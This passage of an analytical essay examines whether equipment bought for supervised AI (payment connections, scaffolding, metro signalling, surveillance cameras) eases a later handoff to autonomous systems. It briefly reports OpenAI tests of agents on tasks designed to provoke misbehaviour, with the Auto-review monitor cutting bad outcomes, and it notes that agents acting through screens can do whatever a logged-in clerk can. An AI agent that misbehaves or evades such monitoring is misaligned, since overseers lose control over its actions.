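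Supervised AI also reduces the benefit of a later handoff. Suppose a clerk working unaided spends ten minutes on a refund, and a clerk who approves drafts spends two. Removing the unaided clerk saves ten minutes per refund, while removing the assisted one saves only two. If the benefit is proportional to the time saved, the supervised shop starts from $6,000 instead of $30,000 and needs a twentyfold increase to reach its $120,000. That takes 4.3 doublings, one more than the shop starting from scratch. So a good advisory system could delay the handoff. The delay would be smaller if the main attraction were something faster clerks can't provide, such as refunds at three in the morning.

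The formula leaves out obstacles that money can't remove, such as the insurer's three-year refusal to cover unsupervised refunds. In that case, the handoff happens when the refusal ends or on the formula's date, whichever is later. The assumption about when firms act matters less. A firm that waits for the most profitable moment should hand off once a year's benefit covers a year's interest on the cost. The interest rate changes both firms' thresholds by the same factor, so the gap between the firms stays the same.

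### The Paris metro

The Paris metro is a real-world test of premise 1, because most of its trains ran automatically long before the operator, RATP, removed any drivers. *Automation in urban public transportation* (Brodeo, 2016) traces the city's automation back to the 1950s and puts 90% of the network at GoA2, with a driver still in the cab. If supervised and unattended trains used largely the same equipment, RATP could have removed the drivers cheaply.

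RATP opened Line 14 in 1998 as a driverless line from the start. In 2003 it studied whether it could convert an old line, and it chose Line 1, which dates from 1900 and was the busiest in the city, with about 750,000 passengers a day. The first driverless trains carried passengers in November 2011. According to Rail Engineer's *Paris Metro Line 1*, the project cost €600 million:

- **New trains, €400 million.** They had no cab and no walls between cars. Each car had cameras linked to the control room and a passenger alarm that brought up the pictures automatically.
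- **New train control and telecoms, €150 million.** The signalling that had supported automatic driving with a driver gave way to a new system. Three separate radio systems carried train control, video and voice.
- **Platform doors, about €50 million.** Engineers had to strengthen and raise the old platforms first, working mostly at night.

The conversion also needed labour agreements, which don't appear in that breakdown. Line 1 had about 250 drivers whose jobs would disappear. RATP offered them driving work on other lines, retirement once the conversion was complete, or training for more senior posts in the control centre and stations. It signed one agreement with the unions in 2004 and two more in December 2007. Rail Engineer ranks the platform works and the changes to working conditions as the hardest parts of the project, although the platform doors accounted for only about a twelfth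 of the money.

Much of the new equipment replaced work the driver had done unaided. Churchill (2012), RATP's project director for the conversion, explains in *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* that on a conventional line the driver watches for passengers who fall into the gap at a curved platform or get stuck between the train and the platform doors. To run trains without a driver, RATP had to fit rubber-toothed steps below the platform edge, emergency bars that unlock the doors and, at the sharp curves of Bastille station, laser sensors. The automatic pilot had worked without this equipment because a driver was there to watch for these dangers.

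That counts against premise 1, but the €600 million overstates the cost of the handoff. Churchill writes that Line 1 was the only line where all the subsystems that a driverless system would replace were at the end of their lives. RATP would soon have had to renew much of the equipment anyway, so the handoff cost only the extra spending beyond an ordinary renewal. The existing trains dated only from 1997, so RATP moved them to Line 4, which needed trains. RATP also reused some of what it had learned on Line 14, taking the specifications for the new trains and control system largely from there.

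The choice of Line 1 also shows how installed equipment can delay a handoff. Churchill notes that converting another line would have meant scrapping equipment that hadn't yet paid for itself. Old connections rarely block new ones in software, but a railway has a reason to keep its drivers for as long as the equipment that suits them lasts, which may be another twenty years. RATP renewed the control systems of lines 3, 5 and 9 around 2015 and kept them at GoA2, so those lines will probably be poor candidates for conversion for some time.

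The second conversion, of Line 4, was no easier. Automating the 14 km line cost €480 million, or about €34 million per kilometre, Railway Gazette reported. Only 20 of its 52 trains were new, so it reused more than Line 1 had, but the control system had to handle three types of train. RATP and the regional transport authority decided on the project in 2013, and manual driving ended in December 2023. RATP's chief executive, Jean Castex, called it more challenging than Line 1. RATP plans to convert Line 13 next, where new trains will run with drivers from 2027 and without them from 2032. This is much closer to the sequence in premise 2, because RATP is buying the trains for supervised use and already plans the handoff.

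Castex also proposed unattended operation for lines 7 and 8, partly because RATP had difficulty recruiting drivers. The existing plan was to keep a driver on those lines. A labour shortage raises the benefit of a handoff even when the equipment stays the same.

London reached a different decision from similar facts. Full automation of the Underground would have a capital cost of more than £7 billion and a net cost, after savings and extra revenue, of £5.6 billion, according to a leaked Transport for London document reported in Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'*. According to the document, conversion would be reasonable value only as part of a wider upgrade of lines and trains. Sadiq Khan, London's mayor, later said that a government-led study, with advice from Paris, had reached much the same view, according to CiTTi Magazine. He said the most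 practical time to convert a line would be when new trains, signalling and platform doors arrived together.

The Paris conversions have paid for themselves, or should. According to Brodeo, the Line 1 investment brings a return within 15 years. UITP, the International Association of Public Transport, estimates that an operator can recover the money within a decade if it times the conversion to the end of the old equipment's life, International Railway Journal reports.

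### New lines and converted lines

At the end of 2023, the world had 2,279 km of fully automated metro in 60 cities, or 11% of all metro track length, according to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). That length had grown by 75% since 2020. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* gives a lower figure for 2023, 1,686 km, from a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger. The two counts probably define a metro differently. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP's international arm, puts the current length at more than 2,300 km and forecasts that it will double by 2030.

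Most of this length has never had drivers. The closest figure for the split between new and converted lines is a forecast in UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018*. Based on confirmed projects, UITP expected 87 new lines or extensions by 2028, with conversions making up less than 7% of the added length, all in Europe. At the time, UITP listed two completed conversions, in Nuremberg in 2009 and on Paris Line 1 in 2012. Others have followed or are under way, including Line 6 in Madrid, which the city's operator presented at a UITP event in February 2026.

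A new driverless line isn't a handoff, because no driver ever ran it. Metros have become more autonomous mainly by building such lines, without help from the supervised equipment already on older lines. This partly reflects where metros are being built. China alone had 43% of the world's metro length by 2023, much of it recent, and a city with no old lines has nothing to convert. Even so, most new metro still has drivers. UITP's figures imply that automated lines made up about 980 km of the roughly 3,160 km added between 2020 and 2023.

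Premise 1 may become truer for metros over time. RATP Dev notes that operators increasingly install platform doors on lines that keep their drivers, so the doors would already be in place if those lines were converted later. Eric Peissel of the engineering firm WSP told RATP Dev that upgrading an existing line to GoA3, which keeps an attendant on board, can give a good return without the cost of doors.

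### Digitised firms and the adoption of AI

For offices and factories, the nearest evidence on premise 2 comes from surveys of whether firms with digital records and cloud computing (computing power and software rented over the internet) also use AI. *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* (Zolas, Kroff and colleagues, 2020) introduced a Census Bureau survey of 850,000 American firms, which had to answer by law. The survey covered how much of their information was digital, how much they spent on cloud services, and whether they used technologies such as machine learning and robots. Most firms with digital records used no AI, but most firms that used AI or other advanced technologies also had digital records and cloud services.

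Using the same survey, McElheran, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *AI adoption in America* that fewer than 6% of firms used any of five AI-related technologies. The earlier working paper of the same title puts the share at just over 18% when weighted by employment. Both figures are for 2017, before today's chatbots. A hierarchy in one year's data fits the idea that digitisation leads to AI, but it doesn't show that firms that digitised earlier adopted AI earlier.

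In a later survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*) found that 22.8% used some AI in 2021, despite widespread digitisation. AI use was correlated with cloud computing and predictive software, but not with older on-site computer systems or software that only describes what has happened. So old equipment may contribute little to a handoff, as it did on Line 1.

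The best evidence on the order of events is *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, by OpenAI staff and paid academic contractors. It compares American public companies that adopted the product in 2024 or 2025 with companies that hadn't, using investments accumulated by 2021, before the product existed. Companies with more capitalised software per employee were more likely to adopt it, but adoption was more strongly associated with past spending on administration, sales and management (a coefficient of 0.020, against 0.008 for software). Without technology companies and other research-heavy sectors, the software coefficient fell only to 0.006 and the administrative one halved, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

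These correlations may come from good management rather than any effect of the equipment. Capable managers tend to keep records in order, buy good software and try new tools early. If management is the cause, giving a badly run firm a cloud contract wouldn't make it adopt AI sooner. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that their results aren't causal and suggest that larger firms may be better at finding uses for a new tool and redesigning work around it.

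The plant survey supports part of this explanation. Larger plants and plants with structured management of production were more likely to use AI, but plants that were already more productive weren't, so "better-run" has to mean better organised rather than more efficient. Castellacci's review of 44 studies of firms and AI points to the same problem in research on the results of adoption. It cites work by Calvino and Fontanelli, who found that the productivity gains of firms that bought AI disappeared once they accounted for differences in which firms adopt, while the gains of firms that developed their own remained.

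Industry is another possible common cause. Anthropic (2025) reports from Census Bureau data that one in four businesses in the information sector used AI in August 2025, about ten times the rate in accommodation and food services. A software publisher's product is digital, which gives it both digital records and uses for a language model. But Chatterji and colleagues found that larger companies adopted more within the same industry, so industry can't explain everything. A firm may also buy cloud services because it already plans to use AI.

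A stronger test would compare firms that had to digitise for an unrelated reason, such as a new tax law, with similar firms that the law didn't cover. If the first group adopted AI sooner, that would suggest the equipment itself was partly responsible. This test would still measure adoption rather than handoffs, and there is little research on handoffs so far. Castellacci leaves agents out of his classification partly because their spread is recent and poorly documented.

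Chatterji and colleagues have one result that separates the effect of installed equipment from the effect of better AI. The amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced for its customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold even among firms that had already adopted it by June 2025. But use accelerated in early 2026 for all groups of adopters at the same time. If time since installation had been the main cause, the groups would have accelerated at different dates. The researchers attribute the rise to developments that affected all customers, which could include better models or new features. Almost all of this use was ordinary chat, with people reading the answers, so it shows how quickly firms come to rely on AI advice but is little evidence of when they stop checking it.

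## Whether autonomous systems need the installed base

The cost table for the refund desk assumed that an autonomous system would run on the payment connection, records and agent software that the shop had bought to help its clerks. That assumption may be wrong. A capable agent might use the shop's ordinary screens instead of the payment connection. The shop might have to remove old equipment before an autonomous system could work well, and better models might make the software now built around them unnecessary. Some writers also expect firms to change so slowly that what they have installed hardly matters.

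### The drop-in remote worker

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, forecast that by 2027 AI would look much like a "drop-in remote worker". He had worked at OpenAI, and the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The chatbots of 2024 had more ability than they could use, because they couldn't operate a computer, learn a company's context or work on one project for weeks.
2. Developers would remove these limits, a process he calls "unhobbling".
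3. The result would join a company as a new employee does, reading its documents, messaging colleagues and using its software.
4. Fitting weaker models into a firm takes a lot of work on processes and infrastructure, while a drop-in worker needs little. Many firms might therefore still be struggling with the weaker models when the drop-in worker arrived, and automation could come in a jump.

If he is right, firms that spend money connecting today's models are paying for a stage that other firms can skip. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* repeated the idea, suggesting that businesses won't necessarily need custom APIs or connectors because the model can operate their software itself.

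An agent of this kind receives a picture of the screen, replies with a mouse click or typing, and gets a new picture. When OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks, came out in 2024, the best agent finished fewer than 12.2% of them and people finished 72.4%, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on a revised version of the test using only the screen, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

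Those tasks take a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 jobs that take a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim through an old reimbursement portal. It has to pick the right amount out of messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and notice a message that changes the task halfway through. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the jobs and earned 54.8% of the partial marks. The agents clicked accurately enough, but they failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages, guessed when they could have asked the user, and skipped the final checks.

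Scores rose within months. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model earned a partial score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per job, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, earned 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Both figures cover only the jobs that can be done without internet access. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial and 41.7% fully complete. That run used modified tasks and grading, so its results are only loosely comparable with June's 20.6%.

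The gap between partial and full completion matters for a handoff. An agent that gets three quarters of an expense claim right is already useful under supervision, because an employee can fix the rest in a few minutes. If nobody fixes it, the claim is rejected. In September 2026 screen agents were good assistants on long jobs but could not reliably replace employees, although at the current pace of improvement Aschenbrenner's date doesn't look far off.

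### Screens against special connections

Firms can skip the connections only if agents do about as well without them. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave the same model the same tasks and operations, either as buttons on a screen or as text commands. On four kinds of task, including finding a way through a building and marking objects in a video, the scores differed by at most four points, and the model did better with the screen on two. But the researchers had written the on-screen software themselves and given it the controls each task needed, which is help that a twenty-year-old stock program doesn't offer.

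*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, such as renaming audio tracks or editing slides. The best screen agent completed 59.1%, while the best agent using typed commands completed 48.2%, despite running on a newer model. The typed commands did worse because they could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the researchers checked. Once the researchers supplied the missing commands, success rose to 69.3%. They knew what the tests would check when they added the commands, so 69.3% is closer to an upper limit than to a fair score.

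On phones, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found that command-line agents outperformed screen agents by 27% to 47%, but on 45 tasks selected to suit commands. Together, these tests suggest that agents work better through a connection than through the screen when the connection covers the whole job, and worse when it doesn't.

Connections also save time and money. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the best command-line agent averaged 188 seconds per task, compared with 456 for the best screen agent. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) compared commands they built for agents with the programming interfaces that desktop applications already had. The new commands cut the text the model processed by about 73% but raised success by less than four points.

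Agents also often don't use the tools they are connected to. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) cites a finding that even strong models used their available MCP tools on only 36.3% of desktop tasks. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared agent programs on a single software task, and two that couldn't use MCP finished every run with ordinary commands. MCP download and server counts are therefore weaker evidence of readiness for autonomy than they seem.

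An agent that works through the screen still needs most of the installed base, including an order system, a payment page, a login and the firm's records. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, makes its test tasks self-contained, but most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with existing code. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a new hire or a freelancer as the fair comparison for an AI. At the refund desk, a new hire who can read ten years of past decisions will do better than one who can't.

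Agents that can use software through the screen extend premise 1 to more firms. Such an agent could take over even a desk where the clerk retypes approved refunds, so nearly every office already has an interface that agents could use to act, including offices that never bought anything for AI. This weakens premise 2, because firms don't get a head start from equipment that their competitors also have.

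A firm may still want the special connection to keep control. A payment connection can refuse any refund above $50, but an agent logged in as a clerk can do whatever the clerk can. The approval gate also gets less information when the agent works through the screen, since it must infer that a click at some point on the screen is about to move money. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends using structured calls wherever they are adequate and the screen as a fallback, with the same rules for both.

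### Old equipment that gets in the way

Some equipment may hinder an autonomous system. The economic historian Paul David gave the classic example of this problem in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), a paper on why electricity took so long to do much for factory productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts that drove the machines by belt, so the machines had to stand near the shafts. Many owners who switched to electricity at first just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little.

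The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build on one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. David argued that the switch was slow because the old factories still worked, so scrapping them didn't pay. He linked about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

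A refund desk with an AI adviser resembles the factory with one large motor. Its software puts cases in a queue, writes a draft and waits for a person to review it. A desk designed without clerks might check the refund while the customer is still typing and ask for a better photo on the spot. It would not need the queue, the draft or the review screen, just as redesigned factories did not need the shafts and belts. But those factories could still use the existing wiring and power stations, much as the new desk could still use the existing order records and payment account.

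Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why this kind of rebuilding looks like failure at first. If a shop has its clerks spend a month redesigning the refund process, its accounts show a month's wages and no output, so measured productivity falls. In later years the better process raises output, but nobody has counted it as an asset, so productivity looks higher than it is. They estimated that, after correcting for such hidden investment around computers and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. Making computers productive therefore depended in large part on new ways of working, which didn't come with the computer. A firm that arranges its work around a human reviewer has made some of that investment, but it may have to redo part of it when it removes the reviewer.

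Su, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*, analysed 138 conference talks given between September 2024 and September 2025 by people who build agents at work. Teams tended to adapt an existing system if they could plug agents in through APIs, reuse familiar tools and rely on a mature standard such as MCP. They tended to build a new one if the old system couldn't support planning and complex reasoning, or if it handled people, tools and models in ways that didn't fit together. Fixed workflows suited predictable tasks, but highly autonomous systems for unpredictable work often required substantial rebuilding.

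On that evidence, the refund desk's current system would probably still work after a handoff, because most refunds are predictable, while an agent that negotiates with suppliers might need a new one. The speakers may not be typical, since teams seldom give talks about projects they dropped. Many of them described staged rollouts that began with simple tasks and gradually gave the agents more autonomy, which suggests they did not expect to start again at each step.

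Routine software updates remove some of the obstacles to agents. Wu, Tao and Guo ran the same agents on the same 255 tasks in old and new releases of six desktop programs. Success was higher on the newest release than on the oldest in all 12 combinations of model and program. With Claude Haiku 4.5, success in QGIS, a mapping program, rose from 33% to 65%. One reason was that newer versions had single commands for jobs that used to take many. The developers made these changes for people, so a firm that keeps its software up to date is also making it easier for agents to use, without intending to.

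Tesla's cars are a harder case for premise 1. In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. In 2019 it introduced a faster computer, Hardware 3, again told buyers that the cars had everything they needed, and installed it in older cars whose owners had paid for the Full Self-Driving package. In January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that Tesla would have to replace Hardware 3 too for owners who had bought the package. Hardware 3 could run the supervised version, in which a driver watches the road, but was too weak for the unsupervised one.

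The brakes, steering and motors weren't the problem, and a car's computer is far easier to change than a metro line's signalling. Still, Tesla had twice told customers they had already paid for the part that turned out to be missing. Calling a system "ready for autonomy" means predicting what future software will need, and a company that has never run the autonomous version has little evidence for that prediction.

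### Better models and the scaffolding around them

Better models may need less agent scaffolding. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) compared Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both commercial products, with METR's own simple scaffolds, one of which is little more than the basic agent loop. It concluded that neither product beat METR's default scaffolds, at least with the models Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A reply under the critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* concedes that METR's confidence intervals are large, so the comparison could have missed a modest advantage.

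Results on ARC-AGI-3 seem to contradict METR's. This benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The setup moved the scores a great deal:

| Model | Generic setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (semi-private games) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
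| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the second from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test. For GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC Prize's results table lists the 100%, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported the 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

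The adapted setup contains no special tools for the games. The generic setup that OpenAI tested in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning and summarises long histories. With GPT-6 Astra, it was also about 3.7 times faster, and the score stayed above 96% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

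Both sets of results may mean that a model needs its memory intact but gains little from more elaborate machinery. The model's supplier provides this kind of memory as a setting, so a business doesn't have to build it. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* points out that the saved reasoning can't move to another supplier's model. There are also signs that newer models get the benefit of an adapted setup without needing one. GPT-6 Astra on the generic setup scored well above GPT-5.6 Sol on the adapted one, although the two played different sets of games.

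Even some of the software that restrains agents may matter less with better models. OpenAI tested agents on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, with and without Auto-review, software that checks the agent's actions. Auto-review cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3%. GPT-6 Astra's rate was only 2.4% without Auto-review, leaving few bad outcomes for it to prevent, and 1.8% with it. A spending limit is different because it caps the possible loss whatever the model does, and an insurer can read it before agreeing to cover the desk.

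Absorption weakens premise 2 more than premise 1. If a new model makes part of the scaffolding unnecessary, it does so for both the supervised desk and the autonomous one, and the two still share what remains. But the money an early adopter spent on its own memory system and prompts gives it no head start over a newcomer who gets the same ability with the model. How much the agent costs to run may still depend on the scaffolding. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, five widely used agent programs cost between 5 and 28 times as much as the two that couldn't use MCP, though on only one task.

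### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy only as fast as people and institutions adapt. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products, adopting those products, and the slower work of changing organisations, laws and habits so that the technology has its full effect. Better models speed up the early stages much more than the later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades, with the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous, and cite the electrification of factories as a precedent. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, which would mean that people keep control in many cases where they could hand it over.

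GPT-6 Astra has not settled whether autonomous systems need the installed base. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, called the model extraordinary but predicted that redesigning the world around such systems would take many years, quoting the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that "the human bottlenecks are slow".

This argument is about timing, so premise 1 can still be true even if the argument is right. A shop could take thirty years to let an autonomous system handle its refunds and use the same payment account before and after. Under the timing formula, slow progress makes the equipment matter more. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against premise 2 is stronger where the obstacle is a law or an insurer.

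A handoff to autonomous systems can happen without another slow period of adoption. Developers spent more than a year supervising Claude Code, learning to work with it and connecting it to their projects. Anthropic then gave it more autonomy by changing the default in software they already had. A railway or a hospital can't hand over control through a software update like this, because an outside body has to approve the autonomous version specifically. Where no one outside the firm has to approve the change, a long and cautious period of supervised use can end quickly.

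### Layers and fields where the premise holds

The objections affect the parts of the installed base very differently:

| Part | Does an autonomous system need it? | What weakens the need |
|---|---|---|
| Records and written policies | Yes, almost always | Little, since a new model doesn't know the firm's past cases |
| Business software and accounts | Yes | A complete rebuild of the process |
| Special connections for AI | Often not, though they are cheaper to use and easier to limit | Agents that work through screens |
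| Scaffolding that adds ability | Less with each generation of models | Memory and planning supplied with the model |
| Scaffolding that sets limits | Not to function, but often to get permission | More reliable models, in part |
| Queues and screens built for a reviewer | No, and they may obstruct it | Redesign around the autonomous system |
| Sensors and on-board computers | Yes, and often better ones than the supervised system has | Spare capacity in the original equipment |

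Premise 1 is most secure in coding, where both modes use the same agent, files and tests. It also holds for office work that already runs on digital records, such as refunds, expense claims and customer accounts, but the part that lasts there is ordinary business software, much of which the firm bought for reasons unrelated to AI. The parts bought specially for AI are the most likely to become unnecessary. The premise fails where the work depends on things employees remember or notice but nobody writes down, because the data is missing.

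The link between today's infrastructure and later autonomy is weakest for machines that move among people. Cars and trains keep their motors and brakes through a handoff, but a car may need a new computer, as Teslas with Hardware 3 did, and a train line may need cameras and platform doors, as in Paris. General models could reduce the cost of the control software. Aggarwal and Welleck trained an ordinary vision-language model, which takes in images and text, on 1,000 demonstrations of two gift-box tasks for a simulated pair of robot arms. It succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 59% for a model designed for robots. Such a model might one day run a train from the same display the driver uses, but it would need a camera at the back to see a coat caught in a door there.

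## Sensors and records put to new uses

To put existing sensors or records to a new use, a police department may need only a software update for a camera already on a pole, and a company may need only its old records. A metro operator, by contrast, has to buy cameras before it can take drivers off its trains. New uses of existing sensors and records add to what a later autonomous system could draw on, even when people keep making every decision.

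### Function creep, upgrades and handoffs

Critics often call the expansion of a system beyond its original purpose function creep. *The Concept of Function Creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that transforms the system without anyone quite noticing and is therefore open to challenge. The proper activity of a licence-plate camera is reading plates. If its owner adds search, then alerts, then live video, each step looks small, but together they create a different kind of system, one that the people it films could reasonably have objected to if asked. Koops wrote the paper because hundreds of publications a year used the term without explaining why an expansion should count as creep rather than innovation.

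A planned upgrade makes a system better at the job its buyers and the public already know about. A handoff changes who makes the decisions, whether or not the system also gets a new function.

| Change | New function? | Who decides on each action? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plate camera takes sharper pictures at night | No | Officers | Upgrade |
| A plate camera starts to stream live video | Yes | Officers | Function creep |
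| Claude Code's auto mode replaces permission prompts | No | Software | Handoff |
| A drone launches itself whenever a camera spots a listed car | Yes | Software | Both |

### Flock's cameras

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells solar-powered roadside cameras that photograph passing cars. Its software reads each car's plate and logs the make, model, colour and other identifying details, and police can search the records of thousands of other jurisdictions as well as their own. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) reports that homeowners' associations were the first customers, that police contracts later came to dominate, and that by August 2026 the cameras were in more than 5,000 communities.

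The system gained most of its newer functions in about a year:

- **October 2024.** Flock bought Aerodome, a maker of software for police drones, as Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Expands Into Drones for Law Enforcement with Acquisition of Aerodome* (2024) reported.
- **February 2025.** A press release from Flock Safety (2025) announced that officers could search all its plate and video cameras in plain language, for example for a "blue SUV with a racing stripe". The same release introduced alerts about suspect vehicles that cameras had detected in several states.
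- **Mid-2025.** Flock Safety (2025) extended the search to cameras that other agencies share and to video from other manufacturers' systems. Officers could also set a standing alert for a description, such as a person in an orange vest, though descriptions of people worked only on video feeds. The company said that every existing plate camera would soon be able to record video through a free, optional software update.
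- **September 2025.** Police were using drones to read plates from the air, the digital rights group EFF reported.

Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argues that with the movement alerts, Flock now generates suspicions as well as helping officers follow up their own. Officers used to start with a suspect and look for the car, but now software also scans the movements of every car in the database and gives them suspects. Officers still decide whether to stop anyone, so they have not handed over control, but the software now influences whom they consider.

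Police also put the records to new uses without any new software. Stanley describes search logs in which local officers looked up cars for federal immigration agents, and a Texas officer who searched nationwide for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the Washington Post had found more than 50 cases of officers searching for unauthorised reasons, often to follow wives or former partners.

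The video update shows that Flock's cameras can gain a new function with little permission. Flock's marketing promised "No new hardware, no permits, no extra cost", according to 404 Media's *Flock's CEO Says its ALPRs Don't Do Video*. City councils often learn about a project through a permit or purchase order, so a free update to installed cameras can go ahead without the council hearing about it. In Dunwoody, Georgia, an activist obtained text messages from January 2026 in which a Flock employee asked a police officer whether the cameras could stream video yet, and who had turned the feature on. The officer replied that it had been running for about a month and that he had been working on it with Flock's director of product. In July 2026 Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, was still telling a Los Angeles television station that the cameras take "a static picture of a car".

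Dunwoody also uses a Flock drone that can reach an incident before officers do, according to AJC's *Flock Safety's fastest-growing business is police drones* (2026). The drones and their docks are new hardware that must be bought rather than added in a quiet update, but they build on the older system. In Firehouse's *Flock 911 Aerodome Prompts Drone Launches During 9-1-1 Calls*, plate matches and live emergency calls appear on the drone pilot's screen, and the pilot can launch without waiting for a dispatcher, though the launch still depends on a human pilot.

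A version for private sites leaves people even less to do. Flock Safety explains that after a camera or audio alert, an operator can send the drone with one click, and it flies to the location by itself. As at the refund desk, the equipment is largely paid for, and launching on the alert alone appears to require only legal permission and software to skip the click. The product operates under Part 107, the American rules for small commercial drones, which make a certified remote pilot responsible for each flight.

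### Ring's doorbells

Ring, which Amazon owns, sells doorbells and home cameras that record who comes to the door. Ring's *ICYMI* (2025) announced several AI features that October, including Search Party, which looks for lost dogs. When a neighbour reports a missing dog in the app, AI checks the recordings of nearby outdoor cameras for a match. If it finds one, the camera's owner can choose whether to share the video. T3's *New Ring cameras get Search Party feature that can find lost dogs* reports that Search Party works with most Ring cameras and is on by default, which annoyed many users.

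Ring required approval to share footage but not to scan it, so cameras joined neighbourhood searches unless their owners changed the settings. A matching system for dogs is harmless enough, but EFF's *No One, Including Our Furry Friends, Will Be Safer* warns that Ring could one day combine it with its face recognition to search a neighbourhood for a person. Ring hasn't announced any such product.

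Ring's face recognition feature, Familiar Faces, names regular visitors in the owner's alerts. According to *Introducing Familiar Faces*, it is off until the owner turns it on, and the owner can label up to 50 people. The owner's permission does not cover a courier or a neighbour's child whose face the camera compares with those labelled faces.

| Change | What the company reused | What it added | Who gave permission |
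|---|---|---|---|
| Flock's search and movement alerts | Stored photos and plate records | AI search, pattern analysis | Police agencies that were already customers |
| Flock's live video | Plate cameras, poles, data connections | A software update | The agency, by opting in |
| Flock's drones | Plate alerts, emergency calls, police software | Drones, docks, pilots | The agency that bought them, within federal flight rules |
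| Ring's Search Party | Outdoor cameras and their recordings | Software that matches dogs | The owner, by leaving the default alone |
| Ring's Familiar Faces | Doorbell cameras | Face recognition | The owner, but not the visitors |

### Access built into the telephone network

Someone other than the owner can also use installed equipment. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), because digital telephone exchanges were making wiretaps harder. The law required carriers to build networks that could isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to police who had a court order. Congress authorised $500 million to adapt older equipment. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the duty to broadband and to internet telephone services that connect with ordinary phones.

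CALEA includes an approval step much like the refund clerk's. An interception inside a carrier's premises may start only with lawful authority and the "affirmative intervention" of one of the carrier's employees. The drafters evidently saw police as the ones who might go too far, and they placed this step between police and the equipment.

In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to China, whom investigators call Salt Typhoon, had broken into American carriers and may have reached the systems that handle these court-ordered requests. In November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the hackers had copied information covered by such requests, along with customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mainly in government or politics. The White House had counted nine affected companies by the end of the year.

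The case supports only a limited conclusion, because the intruders took much of their haul from ordinary parts of the networks and would have been dangerous even without the wiretap access that CALEA requires. But the carriers also held, in one place, information on whom the US government was watching, and an intruder inside the network doesn't need an employee's approval. An approval step protects only against users who go through it. If a shop has installed a payment connection or agent account, the clerk's approval button restrains the shop's own software but does little against a thief who has the password.

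### Supervision as training data

Supervised systems also produce a record that nobody had before, a log of what the software proposed and how the person responded. At the refund desk, a model learns something different from each kind of response.

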